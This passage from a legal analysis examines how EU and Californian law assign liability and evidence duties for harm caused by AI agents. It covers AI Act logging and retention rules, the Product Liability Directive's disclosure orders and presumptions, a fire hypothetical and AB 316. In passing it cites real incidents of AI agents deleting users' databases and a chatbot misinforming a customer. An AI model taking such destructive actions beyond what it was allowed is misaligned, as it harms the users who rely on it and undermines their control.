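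Design is the hardest of the three to add. Audita grades the parties that took part in the incident, which leaves out the engineer who decided months earlier that approval requests would show only a raw command. An investigator can treat that decision as one more act and ask whether a clearer request would have prevented the deletion. The answer depends on how people respond to clearer requests, and finding that out takes experiments with people. Someone also has to think to include the design among the possible causes, and a developer who supplies both that list and the log has little reason to do so.

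Even with a complete log, a court needs a rule for dividing liability. For systems that combine agents from several companies, Srinivasan suggests three rules that lawmakers could choose from. They could divide liability in proportion to fault, or presume that the developer of the coordinating agent is mainly responsible unless it shows otherwise. They could also make the companies jointly and severally liable, so that the victim can collect the full amount from any one of them, and that company can then seek the others' shares. This last rule suits cases in which the log shows who contributed but not in what proportion, because the victim doesn't have to wait for the companies to settle their shares.

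## European and Californian law on logs and missing evidence

Few victims will see a complete log, so the law has to decide who must keep one and who loses if it is missing. In the EU, the AI Act requires the developers and professional users of some AI systems to keep logs. The new Product Liability Directive requires courts to presume that a product was defective if the defendant withholds evidence. California has no comparable rules for AI agents in general, but since January 2026 it has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm by itself.

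### What the AI Act requires systems to record

The AI Act requires logging only for systems it classes as "high-risk", which must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under *Article 12* (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu), the logs must help to identify when the system presents a risk or has changed substantially, help the developer monitor it after sale, and help the operator monitor it in use.

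The developer decides which events serve these purposes. The log of an agent that screens job applicants might therefore include every application and error but leave out whether a recruiter read a rejection before approving it. The UN's rules for automated cars, by contrast, list each event that must be recorded.

The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a police watchlist. For each use, the log must record the start and end times, the database the system searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. At least two people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. If the police then arrest the wrong person, the log should identify who checked the match, although the Act doesn't require it to show how long they looked.

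*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that the usual logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough to comply with Article 12 when people and AI share high-risk work. It argues that these logs miss unclear roles, poor delegation and weak oversight, which cause many serious failures. The paper describes the practical problem well, but its legal conclusion is less certain. The Act requires the names of human checkers only for biometric systems, and legislators may have left them out for other systems on purpose. But an operator can hardly monitor a system properly if its log omits every human intervention.

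Articles 19 and 26(6) of the EU AI Act require developers and operators, respectively, to keep logs for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Both duties cover only logs under the company's own control. BAUER GROUP's draft compliance notes, *Record-Keeping*, mention this limit for developers. If an agent runs entirely on a vendor's servers, its operator may have no logs to keep.

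### When the duties apply

In July 2026 the EU postponed most of these duties, partly because the technical standards that companies need were late. The new dates are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026):

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Logging and retention for uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 |
| Logging and retention for AI in products listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
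| Compliance of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |
| Reporting of serious incidents (Article 73) | 2 August 2026, but only for high-risk systems |

The reporting duty in the last row starts before the provisions that define a high-risk system. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives August 2026 as the duty's starting date, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms that the amendments did not move the Act's general starting date. The provisions that define a high-risk system don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, a developer can argue that it has no high-risk system to report on.

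Other high-risk systems already on the market are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers every unit of the same design, so a company that sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling that design without the required logs. This gives developers a reason to release products early. Developers of AI agents often replace the underlying language model, so whether their agents stay exempt will depend largely on whether that counts as a significant change.

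Article 12 is general, so companies will look to a technical standard for the details. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have been preparing one on logging for AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970, which was still a draft in 2025. Following a finished ISO standard does not by itself create a legal presumption that a company complies with the Act. The presumption requires a harmonised European standard whose reference the EU has published in its Official Journal.

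### Agents that are not high-risk

According to the European Commission, a system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside safety assessment. It is also high-risk if it has one of the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement.

Most AI agents fit neither description. Annex III does not list booking travel, writing software, publishing blog posts or trading shares. It includes safety components of critical digital infrastructure. Under the 2026 amendments, however, a system used only for non-safety aspects of automation, convenience or user assistance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For cars, the Act leaves the technical requirements to vehicle law. Article 12 would therefore probably not have applied to the crashes in Key Largo and Tongling,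 Citigroup's trading error, the deletions at Replit and Amazon or the attack on Scott Shambaugh, even if they had happened in the EU in 2029.

The 2026 amendments mention "Agentic AI" in a list of codes that the bodies assessing high-risk systems use to describe their expertise. The code creates no duty to log what an agent does.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make it hard to keep an agent out of the high-risk category if its use is close to a listed one. According to the law firm Freshfields, a developer can't avoid the category merely by excluding high-risk uses in its terms of service. Arthur Cox, another law firm, notes that having a person involved doesn't change the classification. The guidelines treat several agents that together influence a listed decision as one system, according to the compliance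 company Secure Privacy.

An operator can also take on the developer's duties without realising it. A company that uses a general office agent to rank job applicants becomes the "provider" (the Act's term for the developer) of a high-risk system, and must make sure the system keeps logs. The original developer must normally help with documentation and technical access, unless it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Such a sentence in the terms of service can therefore leave the operator responsible for logging a system it cannot inspect, even though the same sentence does not protect a developer from the high-risk classification.

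### Preserving the system after an incident

According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), a developer generally has 15 days to report a serious incident, but only ten after a death and two after the most severe events, such as a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning and clear accountability among the aims of reporting. The guidance covers only high-risk systems, because developers of the most powerful general-purpose models report under a separate article.

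The developer also has to investigate. The European Commission's *Article 73*, which gives the official text, requires it to inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, which keeps a replay of the incident possible.

The protection is weak, however. The developer must inform the authorities but does not need their permission. Read literally, the rule also restricts only investigations, so a developer that replaces its model in a routine update the day after an incident may not be breaking it.

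The 2026 amendments added a stronger power for AI systems made by the same company as the general-purpose model behind them. The EU's AI Office supervises these systems and can order the company to retain all data needed to check its compliance with the Act. The AI Office can't use what it collects for any other purpose, such as helping a victim to sue. But a retention order preserves the data, and a civil court could then order the company to disclose them.

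### Product liability: software, disclosure and presumptions

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It applies to products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", so neither law would have covered a product launched that day, because the old rules cover only products from before it. A correction in May 2026 fixed this.

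Under the directive, an injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Software is now a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and an AI developer counts as a manufacturer. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect.

The directive's preamble addresses two problems that arise when people and machines share control. It counts some misuse as foreseeable use, such as when a machine's user loses concentration, so a manufacturer can't treat automation complacency as entirely the user's problem. It also says that a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this causes. This answers Matthias's question about the adaptive lift, although the executive in his example would still get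 nothing, because the directive does not compensate for purely financial losses.

Article 9 of the EU's Product Liability Directive requires a court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal once the claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who attends a hearing. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an understandable form. According to the preamble, disclosure includes documents the defendant must create by compiling evidence it already has, so a developer could not satisfy such an order by handing over millions of unsorted log lines.

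Article 10 leaves the burden of proof with the claimant but makes courts presume a defect in three situations:

1. The defendant fails to disclose the evidence as required.
2. The claimant shows that the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
3. The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or foreseeable use.

The preamble gives a missing log as an example of the second situation, if EU or national law required the product to be able to keep one. The AI Act's logging duty therefore also helps victims in civil cases, but only when the system is high-risk.

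A court must also presume the defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but would face excessive difficulties in proving them, particularly because of technical complexity. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

### A fire and a missing log

Suppose Jonas subscribes to an AI agent that controls the devices in the flat he shares with Eva. One night in 2028, the agent switches on an electric heater with laundry hanging over it, and Eva is badly burned. Jonas tells her he had asked the agent only to keep the flat warm. The developer believes he dismissed a warning. Eva sues the developer, which produces no log.

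She first has to make her claim plausible. The company that made the heater's smart plug gives her a record showing that a command from the agent's account switched it on at 02:14, and the fire brigade's report names the heater as the source. This is probably enough for a disclosure order. What happens next depends on why there is no log:

| Why the developer produces no log | What Eva can rely on |
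|---|---|
| It has the log but refuses to hand it over | The court presumes a defect |
| It never built in logging that the law required | The court presumes a defect if the requirement was meant to prevent this kind of harm |
| It never recorded the session, or deleted the log lawfully | The court presumes a defect if proof would be excessively difficult and she shows that a defect is likely |
| Another company holds the log | National rules on evidence from third parties |

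Eva's case probably belongs in the third row. The agent is unlikely to be high-risk because its purpose is convenience, and the developer cannot disclose a log it doesn't have. Eva would have to argue that the agent probably should not have switched on an unattended heater at night without asking. Complaints from other customers about similar commands would help her. She would not have to explain how the language model works, because the preamble explicitly rules out that requirement for claims about AI systems.

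She also has to show that the defect caused her burns. The court must presume this link if the product's defectiveness "has been established" and the damage is typical of such a defect. A fire is a typical result of switching on heaters unsafely. The directive does not specify whether a presumed defect counts as an established one. If it doesn't count, Eva can ask the court to presume both the defect and the causal link because they are difficult to prove.

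The developer could rebut the presumption by showing, for instance, that Jonas's phone displayed a clear warning and he dismissed it. A complete log would have been the easiest way to show this.

Even if Jonas was careless, the developer would owe Eva full compensation for a defect, because a third party's contribution does not reduce its liability. The developer could try to recover part of the money from Jonas under national law. In Key Largo, by contrast, the driver's share of the fault reduced the compensatory damages that Tesla owed. Under the European rule, who was in control still matters, but mostly in a dispute between the developer and the operator that need not delay the victim's compensation. If Eva had hung the laundry on the heater herself, the court could reduce her award or refuse it.

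Eva has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and who was responsible, but even a high-risk system's log may be gone after six months. The directive doesn't require anyone to preserve evidence before a lawsuit, so her lawyer should write to the developer and the smart plug's manufacturer within days of the fire, asking them to keep their logs and other evidence.

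### Losses that the directive does not cover

The directive allows only people, not companies, to claim compensation, and only for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used exclusively for work, and data used for professional purposes even if the victim also uses the data privately. It would therefore not cover the deletions that Jason Lemkin and Alexey Grigorev suffered, or the damage to Scott Shambaugh's reputation. It also excludes free, open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which may include some of the software that people use to run agents at home.

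An operator is generally not liable under the directive either, unless it built the agent itself, or substantially modified it and then supplied it or put it into commercial use. Victims suing an ordinary operator have to rely on other law, which usually requires proof that the operator was at fault.

The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims for harm caused by AI easier. It would have let courts order developers and operators of high-risk systems to disclose evidence, and presume a breach of duty if they refused. Under certain conditions, courts would also have presumed that the defendant's fault had caused the AI system's output. For systems that were not high-risk, this second presumption would have applied only if proving the link was excessively difficult. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.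 Claims against operators now depend on the fault rules of 27 countries, while claims against manufacturers benefit from common rules on disclosure and presumptions.

Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into their own law. If a country misses the deadline, victims there generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. The country's courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, but they may be unable to create a presumption that contradicts the wording of a national statute.

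### California: the defence that the AI acted alone

Under California's AB 316, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue as a defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* reproduces the law in full. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted".

Legislators were acting mostly as a precaution. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, found no case in which such a defence had succeeded. Its example of a failed attempt is a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and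 ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that courts might read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved. According to a later analysis, the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025), amendments of 2 September 2025 clarified what defendants may still present. Under the final law, they can raise every other affirmative defence and present evidence about causation, foreseeability and whether somebody else was at fault.

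Suppose a customer in California sues the developer of a coding agent that deleted her database. The developer can't escape liability by saying that the agent decided to do it. But it can argue that a disk failure had already destroyed the data, that no careful developer could have expected the deletion, or that the customer had given the agent unnecessary access and ignored a warning. The customer can reply that the developer knew of earlier deletions and had not added a technical block. Both sides need an authorisation record and the developer's record of earlier incidents, because their arguments are about what people and companies did and what they could have expected.

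The law bars the defence that the agent acted on its own, but it allows a developer to make the similar argument that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. A developer may offer the same evidence for both. But foreseeability concerns the developer's care, so the customer can respond with test results, complaints or news of similar incidents. The foreseeability argument will become less convincing as more deletions become public.

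AB 316 does not make anyone liable. According to the committee's analysis, plaintiffs still have to prove every element of their case. A negligence claim fails if everyone involved took reasonable care. The law also doesn't require anyone to keep a log, and it creates no presumption against a defendant who has none. As in other civil cases, a Californian jury may draw conclusions from the wilful suppression of evidence, but a developer that never recorded the agent's actions has no log to suppress.

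### Would firms log less?

A rule that relies on logs may discourage a developer from keeping them, because a complete log could prove that it was responsible. The usual response is to presume that missing evidence would have counted against the party that failed to provide it.

Suppose a developer faces 100 claims of €50,000 each, and complete logs would show that its agent was defective in 40 of them. Without logs, claimants can prove a defect in only 10 cases. If the court presumes a defect whenever a log is missing, the developer rebuts the presumption in 20 cases, all of them among the 60 in which the agent was not defective.

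| Developer's policy | Pays without a presumption | Pays with a presumption |
|---|---|---|
| Keep and disclose every log | €2 million | €2 million |
| Record nothing | €0.5 million | €4 million |
| Record everything, then destroy the 40 damaging logs | €0.5 million | €2 million |

Under the presumption, recording nothing is the most expensive policy for the developer, because it must then pay for 40 harms that its product did not cause. A developer with a reasonably safe product therefore has the most to gain from keeping logs.

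But the presumption does much less to deter a developer that waits to see what the log contains before deciding whether to keep it. Destroying a damaging log costs the developer the same €2 million as disclosing it, and may also hide facts that would interest a regulator, a prosecutor or other victims. Deterring such destruction requires an additional penalty and a way to find out that the log existed, such as a hash that the developer lodged with a third party.

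The European rules do not fully match the right-hand column either. A developer that withholds a log faces a presumption almost automatically, but one that never made a log faces it automatically only if the law required logging, and the law does not require it for most agents. Otherwise, the claimant has to show that a defect is likely. For an agent that is not high-risk, the directive therefore treats a developer that records nothing more leniently than one that keeps records and refuses to disclose them. National courts could reduce this difference by accepting that the absence of a basic log can make proof excessively difficult.

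The risk of discouraging developers from keeping logs is easy to exaggerate, because they need logs to find faults and improve their products. Logs also often help the company that keeps them, as Tesla's pedal data did after the crash in Katy. A more realistic danger is that developers will record selectively, for example by keeping every click a user made to approve an action but not the text the user saw.

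### Where a presumption against the silent party fails

A presumption works badly against small operators. A large developer can weigh the cost of storing logs against the cost of losing lawsuits, but someone who runs an agent on a home computer probably doesn't know that a log might matter. If the disk fails, a court may be unable to distinguish bad luck from concealment, and a presumption would penalize both equally. Winning by presumption is also worth little if a small company can't pay. And if nobody can identify the operator, as in the matplotlib case, there is no defendant to apply a presumption to.

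Neither European law solves this problem, because the directive mostly leaves operators out and the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Lawmakers could limit a presumption to businesses above a certain size, or to operators who give an agent access to other people's money or data. An individual could still meet a modest duty, such as not deleting the agent's default log after learning of an accident.

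Sometimes the claimant holds the log, for example when an agent runs on the claimant's own computer. A defendant that shows why it needs this evidence can ask the court to order the claimant to disclose it. But the directive contains no presumption against a claimant who refuses, so the consequences depend on national law.

A different problem arises when a third party holds the evidence. The company that sells an agent may rent the language model from a vendor, and only the vendor may have the full record of a session. If the vendor deletes that record after 30 days, the seller cannot produce it even if it wants to. Presuming a defect would still encourage the seller to demand better terms from the vendor, but it is less reasonable to expect this of a start-up than of a company with bargaining power.

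A developer could also deliberately have another company store its logs and then tell the court that it has none. The directive does not regulate disclosure by third parties. If the vendor's model was a defective component, Eva could sue the vendor as well, and it would then have to disclose its own evidence, but she may not know which vendor the developer used. It would be simpler to treat a log as at the developer's disposal whenever the developer has a contractual right to a copy. The directive does not define "disposal", so national courts will have to decide whether the term covers such logs.
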